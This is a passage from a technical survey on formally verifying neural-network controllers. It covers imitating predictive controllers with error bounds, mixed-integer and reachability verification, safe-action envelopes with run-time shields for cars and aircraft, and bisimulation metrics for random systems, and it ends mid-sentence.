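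Alsmeier and colleagues tried the method on a simulated chemical reactor. The state consists of four concentrations, each between 0.05 and 0.45 moles per litre. Every half minute the controller sets the concentration of one ingredient in the feed, between 1.00 and 1.50. They chose ε = 0.05, a tenth of the input's range, and designed a robust predictive controller that plans ten steps ahead. They estimated L_π at 3.15, limited L_N to 3.5 and allowed a training error of 0.01, so that

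δ = (0.05 − 0.01)/(3.15 + 3.5) ≈ 0.0060.

The training set needed 6,417,883 points to cover the region where the reference can operate, and each point required solving the reference's optimisation problem. The trained network has three hidden layers of 32 units, and its largest error on those points is 0.0014.

They then ran both controllers from 100 new starting states for 160 steps each. Neither controller broke a limit. The network's largest error in these 16,000 steps was 0.00086, which is 58 times smaller than the bound of 0.05. The network took 0.59 milliseconds per command on average and the reference took 20.73, so the network was about 35 times faster.

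This speed matters little for a reactor that needs a new command every 30 seconds, at least on the laptop they used. It matters more for the drone, which needs a command every 50 milliseconds. The drone's reference took 42 milliseconds on average but 214 in the worst case, while the network never took more than 2.

### The cost of more state variables

The number of training points grows roughly as (R/δ)ⁿ, where R is the width of the state space and n is the number of state variables. In the reactor, R/δ = 0.4/0.0060 ≈ 67, so each additional state variable with the same range multiplies the number of points by about 67 if the radius δ stays the same. The table extends the reactor example on this basis, assuming that each optimisation problem still takes 20.73 milliseconds and that one processor thread solves them all.

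| State variables | Training points | Time to solve them |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.4 million | 37 hours |
| 5 | 430 million | 102 days |
| 6 | 28 billion | 19 years |

These figures are somewhat low for a plain square grid. The corners of a grid cell lie further from its centre in higher dimensions, so the grid also has to become finer, and the fifth variable would multiply the number of points by about 116. Many processors can share the work, but no computer centre can absorb a factor of this size for more than a few added variables, and a drone that moves and turns freely has 12 state variables.

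Doubling δ in four dimensions cuts the number of points by a factor of 16. In an earlier paper on imitating predictive controllers, Alsmeier and colleagues trained the network to match the reference's slope as well as its value at each point. The slope comes from the equations of the solved optimisation problem. On a simulated pendulum with 350 training points, this lowered the network's largest training error and its Lipschitz constant, and both reductions increase δ.

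### The reference's slope and its jumps

The least reliable number in the reactor's certificate is L_π, the maximum slope of the reference. To estimate it, Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen chose 10,000 states, changed each one slightly, and measured how much the reference's command changed. The largest slope they found was 3.1531, and they used it without a safety margin. But the largest slope in a sample is a lower bound on the true maximum, and the proof requires an upper bound. Ten thousand points spread evenly over the reactor's four-dimensional region are about 0.03 apart, five times the covering radius, so a narrow steep stretch could easily lie between them.

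Training reached an error of 0.0014, while the plan required only 0.01, so the bound of 0.05 would still hold if L_π were as high as 4.58, which is 45 per cent above the estimate. This slack makes the certificate believable, but the proof still depends on an estimate of L_π. The constants L_x and L_u, which set the reference's own safety margins, are also numerical estimates.

A jump in the reference is more serious. The earlier theorem of Alsmeier and colleagues assumed one Lipschitz constant for the whole reference, which excludes jumps. The 2026 theorem allows a piecewise smooth reference but requires every state to have a nearby training point in the same smooth region. Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen acknowledge that spacing the training points closely doesn't ensure this by itself, because the regions can have any shape. A kink between two regions is harmless because the command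 is continuous and the same slope limit holds on both sides.

A continuous network's error is at least half the size of a jump on one side of it, so the theorem's conditions can hold across a jump only if the jump is no larger than 2ε. For the reactor, 2ε is 0.1, a fifth of the input's range. The theorem also assumes a little random noise in the plant, so that the state almost surely never lands exactly on a boundary between regions. The noise doesn't help with a larger jump, because the network's error then exceeds ε throughout a strip next to the boundary.

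An on-off controller for the pole cannot meet the condition. If it pushes with a force of p, at a lean of 1 it tolerates an error of at most p − 0.1, because the plant adds 0.1 to the lean. But a continuous network's error is at least p where the controller's output jumps.

In the reactor, the training results rule out most large jumps in the reference. The number of training points suggests that neighbours are about 0.006 apart. Over that distance the network's command can change by at most 3.5 × 0.006 = 0.021. Since the network is within 0.0014 of the reference at both points, the reference's commands at those points differ by at most 0.024. A larger jump would have caused a large training error, unless the reference jumped and returned between two neighbouring points.

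Designers can also choose a reference that is easier to imitate. *On the Sample Complexity of Imitation Learning for Smoothed Model Predictive Control* (2023) describes a predictive controller that softens its hard limits with a logarithmic penalty, which rises as the plan approaches a limit. The slope of the command therefore changes gradually where an ordinary predictive controller's would change abruptly. This smoothness leads to guarantees on the learned policy's performance.

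### Solving for the worst error

For linear plants, a solver can directly find the largest difference between the network and the reference. Fabiani and Goulart (2021), in *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers*, turn the search into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear formulas in which some variables must be 0 or 1. Each ReLU unit gets one such variable, which records whether the unit is on or off. Each limit on the reference's plan also gets one, which records whether the best plan touches that limit. Once we know which limits it touches, the best plan for a linear plant and a quadratic cost satisfies a set of linear equations. The solver then searches over all states and all combinations of these variables for the state where the two commands differ most.

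The result covers the states between the training points, so the proof doesn't depend on how densely the engineer sampled. Fabiani and Goulart use the same encoding to compute the exact Lipschitz constant of a linear predictive controller, which was only estimated for the reactor.

Fabiani and Goulart tested the method on six arrangements of masses joined by springs and dampers, with four to eight state variables and networks of 41 to 73 units. Finding each network's worst error took between 13 seconds and 35 minutes. In all six cases the worst error was below what the reference could tolerate (0.031 against 0.47 in one case), which proves that the state settles near the target. To prove that it converges to the target itself, they also needed the error to change slowly from state to state, and two of the six networks failed that test. The tolerances are less certain than the errors, because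 Fabiani and Goulart numerically estimated some of the quantities that determine them.

Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022), in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, carried out the full reverse procedure for a power converter with two state variables, a current and a voltage. They designed a tube predictive controller to tolerate an input error of 0.1, where the input ranges from 0 to 1. Then they trained a network with two hidden layers of 50 units on 5,000 samples. The solver found a worst error of 0.073, which is within the tolerance, so the network inherits the reference's guarantees wherever the reference can operate. A linear law takes over from the network close to the target. Even with two state variables, 5,000 samples would rarely be enough for a certificate based on coverage alone, and the drone needed 1,231,052.

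Schwan and colleagues also approximated an ordinary predictive controller with no allowance for errors, and this time the worst error was 0.24. They still proved the loop stable by using the reference's own cost as a Lyapunov function, meaning that the cost of the best remaining plan falls at every step under the network's commands. Such a proof allows errors that push the plant in a harmless direction. However, they could only find inner and outer estimates of the set of starting states for which the guarantee holds, and the inner estimate was very conservative. The network runs on an inexpensive microcontroller and computes a command in at most 27.5 microseconds.

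The solving time grows exponentially with the number of units. It also grows with the length of the plan, because every planned step adds limits. The number of state variables has no direct effect, so adding a variable does not multiply the solving time by 67. Fabiani and Goulart also found that the number of state variables had little effect on the solving time, while the number of inputs had a large effect. A larger plant is still usually harder to verify, because it has more limits and needs a larger network.

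This method can't currently handle the reactor. The reactor's chemistry is nonlinear, so the conditions for the best plan remain nonlinear even when the limits the plan touches are known, and the network's smooth units don't divide into "on" and "off". Coverage works for such a system only if it has few state variables. For the large class of nonlinear plants with more, engineers have resorted to statistics.

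### Counting successful runs

Hertneck and colleagues start the loop with the network from randomly chosen states and follow each run until it reaches the terminal set. A run counts as a success if the network stays within the chosen error of the reference at every step. If p runs have a success rate of μ̂, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees a true success rate of at least

μ̂ − √(ln(2/η)/(2p)),

where η is the chance that the sample is misleading. With 100,000 runs and η = 0.00001, the subtracted term is 0.0078. Separate runs are independent of each other, unlike the successive inputs within one run.

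The method works for nonlinear plants and any kind of network, but a high guaranteed rate takes many runs. The program must solve the reference's optimisation problem at every step of each run. According to Schwan and colleagues, Hertneck's team needed roughly 500 hours to guarantee a 99 per cent rate on a problem about as large as one of Schwan and colleagues' two-state examples.

Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees*, replaced Hoeffding's inequality with a version of Bernstein's, which needs fewer runs. Their plant is unstable and has two state variables. The stability proof holds only if the network's error is at most 0.00026, for an input between −2 and 2. To reach that accuracy, they solved 6,000,000 optimisation problems and trained a network with eight hidden layers of 256 to 512 units. Even so, the network exceeded the permitted error at some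 point in about 9 per cent of 100,000 runs, partly because the test requires all five inputs in the network's plan to be accurate, although the plant receives only the first. The guaranteed success rate was 90.5 per cent, compared with the 90.2 per cent that Hoeffding's inequality would have given.

A guarantee of 90.5 per cent would be useless for an aircraft or an infusion pump, but the controller performs much better than that. Yu and colleagues also simulated 500,000 runs from random starting states and checked whether the plant broke a limit. It never did, and every run converged to the target. With no failures in 500,000 independent runs, the true failure rate is below about 0.0023 per cent, at the same confidence level as before. When the evidence is a sample of simulated runs either way, checking safety directly gives a far stronger guarantee than checking the distance from the reference.

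Both figures apply only to starting states drawn evenly from the region where the reference can operate. The few starting states that lead to failure, if any, may lie close together, and a machine that always starts from the same position could start in one of them every time.

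## Refinement: proving that the network stays within a set of safe actions

A network can be far from its reference and still be safe. The pole stays in the safe set as long as each push u satisfies

|1.1x + u| ≤ 1,

where x is the present lean. At a lean of 1, this allows every push from −2.1 to −0.1. The reference pushes with −0.6 there, so a network that pushed with −2 would be off by 1.4, yet it would only move the pole to −0.9.

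A control envelope specifies, for each state, the set of control inputs proved safe there. To certify a network, engineers prove that its command always belongs to the set for the current state. This relation is called refinement, which means that an implementation does only what its specification allows.

### Matching in one direction

The envelope can replace the reference in a simulation proof. As a transition system, the envelope has one step from each lean for every push it allows, while the loop with the network has only one step from each lean. If the envelope can match every step of the loop, its safety carries over to the loop. Bisimulation would also require the loop to match every step of the envelope, which is impossible with a single controller and would add nothing to the safety proof.

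The relation R contains only pairs (x, x), in which both systems have the same lean. The envelope allows many pushes at each lean, always including the network's push N(x), so both systems can move to the same next lean and the trajectory distance is always zero. From a lean of 1, the trained network N brings the pole to 0.51 in one step, whereas the old reference would have brought it to 0.5. The next check starts from 0.51 regardless of where the reference would have been, so no error accumulates.

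The argument also needs an inductive invariant, a set that contains all the starting states and that no allowed step can leave. For the pole, this is the safe set itself. The proof then has two parts. The first shows that every allowed push from a lean in the invariant keeps the pole in the invariant, which depends only on the envelope and the plant. The second shows that the network's output N(x) is an allowed push at every lean in the invariant. N meets this condition because 1.1x + N(x) always lies between −0.49 and 0.51. For the pole, this check is the same calculation as a direct safety proof, since the plant is a single line of arithmetic. For a plant with differential equations, the first part is much harder, but engineers only have to do it once, and the second part does not involve the plant's motion.

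The error tolerance of 0.5 around −0.6x was already a simple envelope. At a lean of 1, it allows pushes from −1.1 to −0.1, which is half the safe range. The full envelope is not centred on a preferred command, so a network that outperforms its reference no longer counts as wrong. A continuous network can also replace the on-off controller despite its large output error, since the ramp networks described earlier satisfy the envelope everywhere in the safe set.

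A continuous network may still be unable to stay within the safe set if the allowed commands fall into separate ranges. Suppose a robot must steer left around an obstacle from one position and right from another, and driving straight on is forbidden from every position in between. A continuous network that steers correctly from both positions must output "straight on" at some position between them.

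Refinement also doesn't guarantee that the controller does its job well. The controller u = 1 − 1.1x satisfies the pole's envelope everywhere, but it drives the pole to a lean of exactly 1 and holds it there forever. This controller could not have been proved equivalent to the reference.

### An envelope for cruise control

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) presents VerSAILLE, a general method for such proofs. The paper explains it with a car that follows another car driving at constant speed. Let p be the gap between the cars and w the speed at which it closes. The controller chooses an acceleration a between −B (full braking) and A at least once every T seconds. The cars collide if p reaches zero.

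Under full braking, the car needs a gap of w²/(2B) to stop closing in. The invariant is therefore

p > 0 and p ≥ w²/(2B),

which means that an emergency brake would still prevent a crash. The envelope always allows full braking. It allows any other acceleration a if an emergency brake would still work T seconds later:

p − wT − aT²/2 > (w + aT)²/(2B).

The left side is the gap after T seconds, and the right side is the gap the car will then need. A further condition excludes the case in which the cars touch and separate again between two decisions. (The paper's main text and appendix give the acceleration opposite signs. Here a positive a means speeding up.)

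Teuber and colleagues set T = 0.1 and A = B = 100. If those are metres and seconds, no real car brakes that hard, so these are test values. With a closing speed of 25, the inequality gives these limits:

| Gap | Allowed accelerations |
|---|---|
| 10 | −100 to 100 (anything) |
| 5 | −100 to about −22 |
| 4 | −100 to about −60 |
| 3.125 | −100 only |

The envelope allows many commands well inside the invariant but only one at its edge. A fixed error tolerance around one reference would have to be narrow everywhere to be safe at the edge.

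The safety proof uses differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that mix software steps with differential equations. In this logic, [α]φ means that φ holds after every possible run of the program α. The claim about the cruise control is

start → [(control; plant)*] p > 0.

The asterisk stands for any number of repetitions, so the claim has no time limit. Teuber and colleagues proved it in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for this logic, by showing that one round of control and motion preserves the invariant. The model's cars move in continuous time, so the proof also covers every moment between decisions. In their work on ACAS Xu, Bak and Tran checked the aircraft only once per second.

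### From the envelope to the network

An existing technique called ModelPlex turns the envelope into a formula that relates the present state to the new command and contains no programs or differential equations. If the formula is true for a state and a command, the envelope allows that command in that state. VerSAILLE then uses a network verifier to check whether the network's command makes the formula false for any state in the invariant.

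If the verifier proves that no such state exists, a theorem guarantees that the claim above holds when the network replaces the envelope. To express this in the logic, Teuber and colleagues describe the network as a program called its "nondeterministic mirror". The mirror picks an arbitrary command and keeps only the runs in which that command equals the network's output. The proof is by induction on the number of rounds. If the state is in the invariant, the verifier's result implies that the network's command satisfies the formula. The envelope could therefore have taken the same step, and since all the envelope's steps end in the invariant, this one does too.

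The theorem covers both ReLU and smooth units such as the sigmoid, but the team's program, NCubeV, handles only ReLU networks. Engineers can retrain the network without repeating the envelope's proof, and the new network doesn't have to resemble the old one.

A network gives sensible output only in the range where it was trained, so the verifier checks only gaps up to 100 and relative speeds up to 200. To make the theorem match, the method adds a range check to the plant model, which discards every run that leaves this range, so the guarantee no longer applies if the car ahead gets more than 100 away.

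The theorem also assumes that the verifier's answer is correct. *Vancomycert* describes establishing a trusted chain of evidence from the automatic verifier to the proof assistant as a central challenge for this kind of work. Like any proof about real numbers, the proof also needs a separate allowance for rounding.

### Conditions with squares in them

Most network verifiers accept only linear conditions in a standard form, but the cruise-control formula contains squares and combines several cases with "and" and "or". Teuber and colleagues therefore built Mosaic, an algorithm that splits such a formula into pieces an ordinary verifier can check.

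Mosaic first encloses each curved condition between straight lines. For closing speeds w between 20 and 30, for example, w² lies between 50w − 625 and 50w − 600. The verifier then checks a linear condition slightly stricter than the exact one. Any command that breaks the exact condition also breaks the linear one, so the verifier cannot miss a violation.

Next, Mosaic cuts the input space into regions. Within each region, the conditions joined by "and" and "or" reduce to a list of forbidden outputs, which the verifier checks all at once. Writing out every combination of conditions separately would repeat the same work many times. For one of the collision-avoidance networks described below, the conditions have up to 39 trillion logically possible combinations, but Mosaic used only about 19,000 queries.

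The straight lines can also produce false alarms, where a command breaks the linear condition but satisfies the exact one. To check each apparent counterexample, Mosaic takes the region around it in which the same ReLU units are on and off. The network is linear there, so Mosaic can replace it with a simple formula and pass the exact polynomial condition to a general arithmetic solver. The solver needs only one variable per network input, however many units the network contains. This step makes Mosaic complete for polynomial conditions, meaning that, given enough time, it either proves the property or finds a real violation.

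### Results for cars and aircraft

Teuber and colleagues trained two cruise-control networks, one with two layers of 64 units and one with four. Analysing a network took between 47 and 300 seconds. The larger network output unsafe accelerations for about 3 per cent of its inputs, and some of these led to crashes in simulation. One crash began with an unsafe output at a gap of about 5 and a closing speed of about 25, where the table above requires firm braking.

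The team used the list of unsafe regions to retrain the network twice, starting about 13 per cent of the training runs inside those regions. The resulting network was provably safe except when the gap was below 0.08 and the relative speed was low, in which case an emergency brake can take over.

For comparison, four tools from a 2022 competition, which compute the reachable states of the closed loop directly, were run on 0.009 per cent of the larger network's state space. Only one proved anything, and it took 711 seconds to prove safety for 0.1 seconds. NCubeV took 124 seconds to prove the retrained network safe over the whole state space for unlimited time, though the comparison slightly favours NCubeV because it had already been given an invariant. Six general-purpose solvers were run on the same problem as NCubeV, and each ran out of memory, ran for more than 12 hours or stopped without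 an answer.

The harder test was a collision-avoidance system that tells pilots to climb or descend, from the same family as ACAS Xu, which gives turn advisories. It uses several networks, each with six hidden layers of 45 units, and the previous advisory determines which network runs next. Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues had published a proved envelope for such systems in 2017, so Teuber and colleagues did not have to find one. They checked all relative heights up to 8,000 feet, vertical speeds up to 100 feet per second, and times of 6 to 40 seconds before the aircraft meet, with an intruder in level flight.

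| Previous advisory (rates in feet per minute) | Result | Counterexample regions | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Proved | None | 0.35 |
| Do not descend | Proved | None | 0.28 |
| Descend at 1,500 or more | Unsafe | 49,428 | 5.45 |
| Climb at 1,500 or more | Unsafe | 34,658 | 5.18 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 | Unsafe | 5,360 | 4.05 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 | Unsafe | 11,323 | 4.89 |
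| Strengthen descent to 2,500 | Unsafe | 5,259 | 3.66 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 | Unsafe | 7,846 | 4.45 |

An envelope may be narrower than it has to be, so a command outside it isn't necessarily dangerous. But for each of the six failing networks, Teuber and colleagues show an advisory that leads to a near-collision. In one case, the pilot is already climbing when the network issues an advisory to descend, and the aircraft nearly collide six seconds later. The proof for "do not climb" succeeded only with Mosaic's exact final step, because the straight-line approximation alone produced false alarms.

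The two successful proofs are more limited than they appear in the table. They leave out the advisory "clear of conflict", so they would not detect a network that fails to warn the pilot when it should. When the intruder is climbing or descending, a partial search found counterexamples for these two networks as well. Each of the two networks can also issue an advisory that switches control to one of the six unsafe networks, so the system as a whole is not safe.

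A network with 270 units is small, but it is large for a proof of this kind. According to Teuber and colleagues, earlier methods for proving safety over unlimited time had not handled more than 30 units in similar settings. Verifiers that handle hundreds of thousands of units check only inputs very close to a given one, such as slightly altered versions of a single image.

Their third case study shows why such a search is worth doing. They trained a network to steer an airship around obstacles in gusty wind, and it flew 30,000 test steps without a crash. NCubeV then found potentially unsafe commands in large parts of the input space, including 72 regions with confirmed counterexamples. The failures required particular sequences of gusts that almost never occur when gusts are random.

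### Finding the envelope and trusting the plant

The method starts from a proved envelope, which engineers can often take from the existing literature for cars and aircraft. For a new machine, they need to find a robust control invariant set, which is a set of states that some controller can always keep the machine in, despite disturbances. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) computes such a set and its envelope from the states reachable over a short time, then uses induction to extend the guarantee to unlimited time. Disturbances make the envelope narrower. If a gust could move the pole by up to 0.1 at each step, the condition would become |1.1x + u| ≤ 0.9, and the allowed pushes at a lean of 1 would run from −2.0 to −0.2.

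The plant model must also be right, and Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) found in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* that it can easily be wrong. They worked on a published case study in which a network drives on a highway and chooses between braking, holding speed and accelerating. Their envelope assumes that the car in front may brake as hard as possible at any moment, while the network's car is guaranteed only weaker braking. It allows the network's car to accelerate only if that leaves enough room to stop behind the other car.

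The case study came with a simulator and trained networks, but the simulator did not match its written description. In the default settings, "brake" only lowered a target speed by 5, so a car travelling at 10 with a target of 20 would speed up to 15. A proof based on the written description would not have applied to that car. Prebet and colleagues changed the setting and trained a new network.

The envelope describes accelerations, but the network scores three actions, so the envelope had to be adapted first. Another refinement proof shows that every step of the adapted controller is a step the original envelope allows. If A refines B and B refines C, then A refines C exactly, whereas the distances in a chain of approximate bisimulations add up.

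The new network failed the check, with 14,917 counterexample regions. Simulations that started from these regions produced 538 crashes in ordinary traffic, all of which the car could have avoided by braking, and 3,593 crashes when the car in front made an emergency stop. Prebet and colleagues blame the training, in which the other cars rarely braked hard.

They then trained a smaller network, with two layers of 16 units, in traffic where cars often made emergency stops. It passed 1,000 tests without a crash, but NCubeV found 11,059 counterexample regions, and simulations started in those regions produced thousands of crashes. In 221 of these simulations, the car crashed even under full braking, which the proof rules out. These 221 crashes occurred because the simulator moves the cars in small time steps. With finer steps, they disappeared, but nearly all the crashes caused by the network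 remained.

### The same envelope as a run-time monitor

Engineers can use a monitor to check each command at run time instead of proving in advance that the network respects its envelope. If a command is outside the envelope, the monitor replaces it with one from a simple fallback controller. For the pole, the monitor would compute 1.1x + u before every push. If the result was outside the range from −1 to 1, it would replace u with the old reference's command, −0.6x. Any network would then be safe, even an untrained one.

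Prebet and colleagues tried this on their first highway network, using full braking as the fallback. They ran 1,000 simulations that began in the invariant and in which the car in front made an emergency stop:

| Controller | Crashes | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 99.6% | 5.44 |
| Network with monitor and fallback | 0% | 16.47 |
| Network with shield | 0% | 16.47 |

A shield overrides the network less drastically than the monitor does. When the network's top-ranked action is forbidden, the shield takes the highest-ranked action that is allowed. In practice, the shielded car held its speed in 6.3 per cent of steps, while the monitored car never did.

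A monitor works with a network of any size because it checks only the network's commands. For most large networks, it is the only realistic option today. It can also raise an alarm when the plant moves in a way the model excludes, which no proof in advance can do. Prebet and colleagues had to relax this second check in their highway simulation because the simulator departed from the model so often that the full check would have switched the shield off in most states.

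The monitor needs a reliable measurement of the state, and the fallback has to be safe everywhere in the invariant and fast enough to take over in time. Full braking meets these conditions, but the drone's predictive controller from the previous section would not, because it is sometimes too slow. Frequent interventions may also ruin the performance that justified using the network. A proof in advance needs no fallback, and it shows where the network is wrong before anyone drives the car. The two approaches combine well, as in the retrained cruise control, where the proof covers nearly all states and an emergency brake covers the rest.

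### Computing the reachable states directly

Engineers can also do without a reference or an envelope. They choose a set of starting states and compute, step by step, a set that contains every state the loop can reach. An annual competition tests tools for this on a fixed group of problems, which Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, describe in detail. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, give the latest results, for four tools and 12 problems. Three of the problems show the range:

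| Problem | State variables | Hidden layers | Time covered | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 of 20 units | 5 seconds | All four tools succeed, in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 of 64 units | 5 seconds | CORA succeeds in 33 seconds and CROWN-Reach in 58 minutes; JuliaReach is inconclusive |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 of 256 units | 40 seconds | No tool succeeds |

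The quadrotor result is impressive because a drone with 12 state variables is far beyond methods that cover the state space with training points. But the proof covers only flights that start within 0.4 of one position, at low speed and with the drone level. In the docking problem, the simulated spacecraft behave well, but the computed set of reachable states grows too large to be useful. In 2025, JuliaReach could verify the docking problem only after the range of starting speeds was halved.

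Progress on these problems was modest between the two competitions. The four tools in the 2026 report reached the same verdicts as a year earlier, although some were faster. JuliaReach cut its time on a double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

A newer method by Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, does better on discrete-time versions of the problems. It joins the network and the plant into one large graph covering all the time steps, then carries linear bounds through the whole graph. The bounds therefore reflect that the plant and the network depend on the same state, which plain intervals ignored in the pole example. If the bounds are too loose, the program splits the range of a state variable, at the start or at a later step, or splits on whether a unit is on or off. It proved six of the eight problem instances whose specifications hold, and no other method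 in the comparison solved an instance that it could not. The cruise-control proof took half a second, but one navigation problem took over 14 minutes, and the method could not solve the quadrotor or docking-spacecraft problems.

Vertical collision avoidance is also one of the competition problems, which allows a rough comparison with the envelope method. The competition's networks are smaller, with five hidden layers of 20 units. The proofs cover ten seconds, four vertical speeds and starting heights between 129 and 133 feet above the other aircraft, whereas Teuber and colleagues covered heights up to 8,000 feet above or below it. However, the direct method accounts for switching between networks and includes "clear of conflict". When the pilot always responds with the middle permitted acceleration, the tools prove two of the four speeds safe and find collisions for the other two, mostly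 in well under a second. With the worst permitted acceleration, only one speed is safe.

Direct computation depends on the plant model as much as an envelope does. One competition tool, immrax, assumes that the network adjusts its command continuously, while the others assume that it holds each command until the next measurement. The single-pendulum controller meets its specification when it holds each command but not when it adjusts the command continuously.

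The direct method can prove progress toward a goal, which an envelope of safe actions does not guarantee. For example, the quadrotor proof shows that the drone reaches its target height and stays there until the five seconds are over. To extend such a proof to unlimited time, the tool would have to show that a later reachable set lies inside an earlier one. The pole's reachable set meets this condition after one step.

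Teuber and colleagues tried to get an unlimited guarantee for the cruise control in this way, using a direct tool to show that no trajectory leaves the invariant. The tool could not handle the curved boundary, so they had to leave out a strip of states next to it. With some settings, the tool then "verified" the original network, which was known to crash, because most of its dangerous commands were in the strip.

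## Random behaviour and learned models of the environment

The cruise-control and highway proofs start from equations for how the cars move. For many machines, engineers have no such equations and can only run and observe a simulator or the machine itself. Gusts and sensor noise also vary randomly from run to run, and many policies trained by reinforcement learning pick their actions at random, with probabilities that the network computes from the state. When a system behaves randomly, engineers usually want to know how likely a failure is, so an equivalence proof has to compare probabilities.

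The standard model is a Markov decision process. For every state s and action a, it gives the probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to each next state s′. Each state has labels, such as "unsafe", and each action earns a reward. Once a policy fixes the probability of each action, no choices remain, and the process is called a Markov chain.

### Bisimulation with probabilities

Kim Larsen and Arne Skou extended bisimulation to random systems in 1989, as *Bisimulation Metrics are Optimal Transport Distances, and Can be Computed Efficiently* (2024) recounts. Put the states of both systems together and sort them into groups. The grouping is a probabilistic bisimulation if any two states s and t in the same group meet two conditions:

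- s and t have the same labels and, if rewards matter, the same reward for every action;
- for every action a and every group G, the total probability of moving into G is the same from s as from t.

Suppose that in the reference, an upright pole starts to lean with probability 0.1 per step. An implementation that also records the direction goes from upright to leaning left or leaning right with probability 0.05 each. These probabilities add up to 0.1, so the two systems are bisimilar when both leaning states are put in one group.

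If the probability of leaning right is instead 0.050001, the total becomes 0.100001 and the systems are no longer bisimilar. Telling them apart by experiment would take hundreds of billions of steps, but any difference in the total, however small, breaks bisimilarity. Probabilities estimated from data are always slightly off, so a learned model is almost never exactly bisimilar to the real machine.

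### A distance between random systems

Josée Desharnais and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no relation with a distance in 1999. Norm Ferns, Prakash Panangaden and Doina Precup adapted it to decision processes in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2012), which first appeared in 2004. Their distance between two states satisfies

d(s, t) = maxₐ ( |r(s, a) − r(t, a)| + γ·W(s, t, a) ).

The first term is the difference in immediate reward. The second compares the possible next states of s and t using the Wasserstein distance W, which matches the probability on the next states of s with the probability on those of t so that the average distance between matched states is as small as possible. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, gives each later step less weight.

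The definition is circular because W depends on d, but a program can compute d by starting with d = 0 everywhere and applying the formula repeatedly. Each round multiplies the remaining error by at most γ, so the values converge to a single solution. In that solution, the distance between two states is zero exactly when they are bisimilar.

*Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (Zurek, Chen and Hanna, 2026) describes the distance as a game. One player chooses actions that expose a difference in rewards, and the other matches up the next states to hide it. The distance is the discounted total difference that the first player can force.

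If V(s) is the highest expected discounted total reward that any policy can achieve from state s, then |V(s) − V(t)| ≤ d(s, t). *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012) extended the metric and its error bounds to continuous states.

For safety, we can use labels in place of rewards. The distance is then 1 if the labels differ, and γW otherwise. It bounds the difference in discounted failure probability, which is the average of γᵀ, where T is the step at which the system first fails and a run that never fails counts as zero. This equals the probability of failing before the run stops, if the run stops with probability 1 − γ at every step. With γ = 0.99, such a run lasts 100 steps on average.

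### What closeness at each step does not bound

Two machines that fail with probabilities 0.001 and 0.002 per step differ by only 0.001 at any one step, but their probabilities of failing within 1,000 steps are 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63 and 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86. A machine that never fails also differs by only 0.001 per step from the first machine, which is certain to fail eventually.

The label distance d between the machine that never fails and the one that fails with probability 0.001 is easy to work out. With probability 0.999 both keep running and are still d apart. With probability 0.001 one fails and the other doesn't, which counts as 1. So

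d = γ(0.999d + 0.001).

This gives d = 0.09 for γ = 0.99, d = 0.50 for γ = 0.999, and d = 0.91 for γ = 0.9999, and d approaches 1 as γ does. Whether the two machines count as similar therefore depends on the discount factor.

Suppose that two systems' next-state probabilities never differ by more than ε, measured by total variation, the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of next states. We can then run them side by side so that they take the same step with probability at least 1 − ε for as long as they have stayed together. The chance that they separate within n steps is at most nε, which gives these limits:

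| Question | Largest difference | With ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted failure probability, γ = 0.99 | γε/(1 − γ) | 0.099 |
| Failure within 100 steps | nε | 0.1 |
| Failure within 1,000 steps | nε | 1 (no information) |
| Failure at any time | No useful bound | None |

Approximation has little effect on discounted properties and properties with a deadline, provided the error per step, ε, is small compared with 1 − γ or with one over the number of steps to the deadline, respectively. A controller that sends ten commands a second takes 36,000 steps in an hour, so bounding the difference over that hour by 0.01 requires ε to be below about 0.0000003.

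The guarantee that failure is impossible carries over from one system to the other only if both allow exactly the same steps and differ only in how likely those steps are. Data can't establish this. About 4,600 steps without a failure rule out a failure probability of 0.001 per step with 99 per cent confidence, but no number of steps shows that the probability is zero.

Zurek and colleagues prove a bound on the undiscounted distance for systems in which any two states, given the same action, share at least a probability α of moving to the same next states. The distance is then at most R/α, where R is the largest difference between two rewards. If each machine earns a reward of 1 for every step it works, its total reward is its lifetime. The machines with failure probabilities of 0.001 and 0.002 last 1,000 and 500 steps on average. The failed state is the only next state they share, so α is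 the smaller failure probability, 0.001, and the bound of 1,000 covers the difference of 500. The machine that never fails shares no next state with a failed one, so α is zero and the theorem gives no bound.

### Learning the reference from data

Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, build a reference for a policy that already exists. They need no equations for the environment, only the ability to run it. From recorded runs of the trained policy, their program learns three things together:

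- an encoder φ, a network that turns each real state into a short string of bits;
- a small decision process whose states are these strings, with its own probabilities and rewards;
- a simplified policy that reads only the bits.

The last step is called distillation. When the real actions are continuous, the program also learns a short list of actions and how to carry them out. A few of the bits are reserved for the labels, so an unsafe real state always maps to an unsafe state in the model.

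The simplified policy can run in the real environment, where the encoder translates each state into bits before the policy acts, and in the model, where a model checker can compute the probability of failure from every state. The remaining task is to bound the difference between the real environment and the model.

Two losses measure it, both averaged over the states that the simplified policy visits in the real environment. The reward loss L_R is the average difference between the real reward and the model's. The transition loss L_P is the average total variation between the model's next-state probabilities and the real ones, after encoding. At every step the model's prediction is off by L_P on average, and an error k steps ahead has weight γᵏ. Adding these up gives

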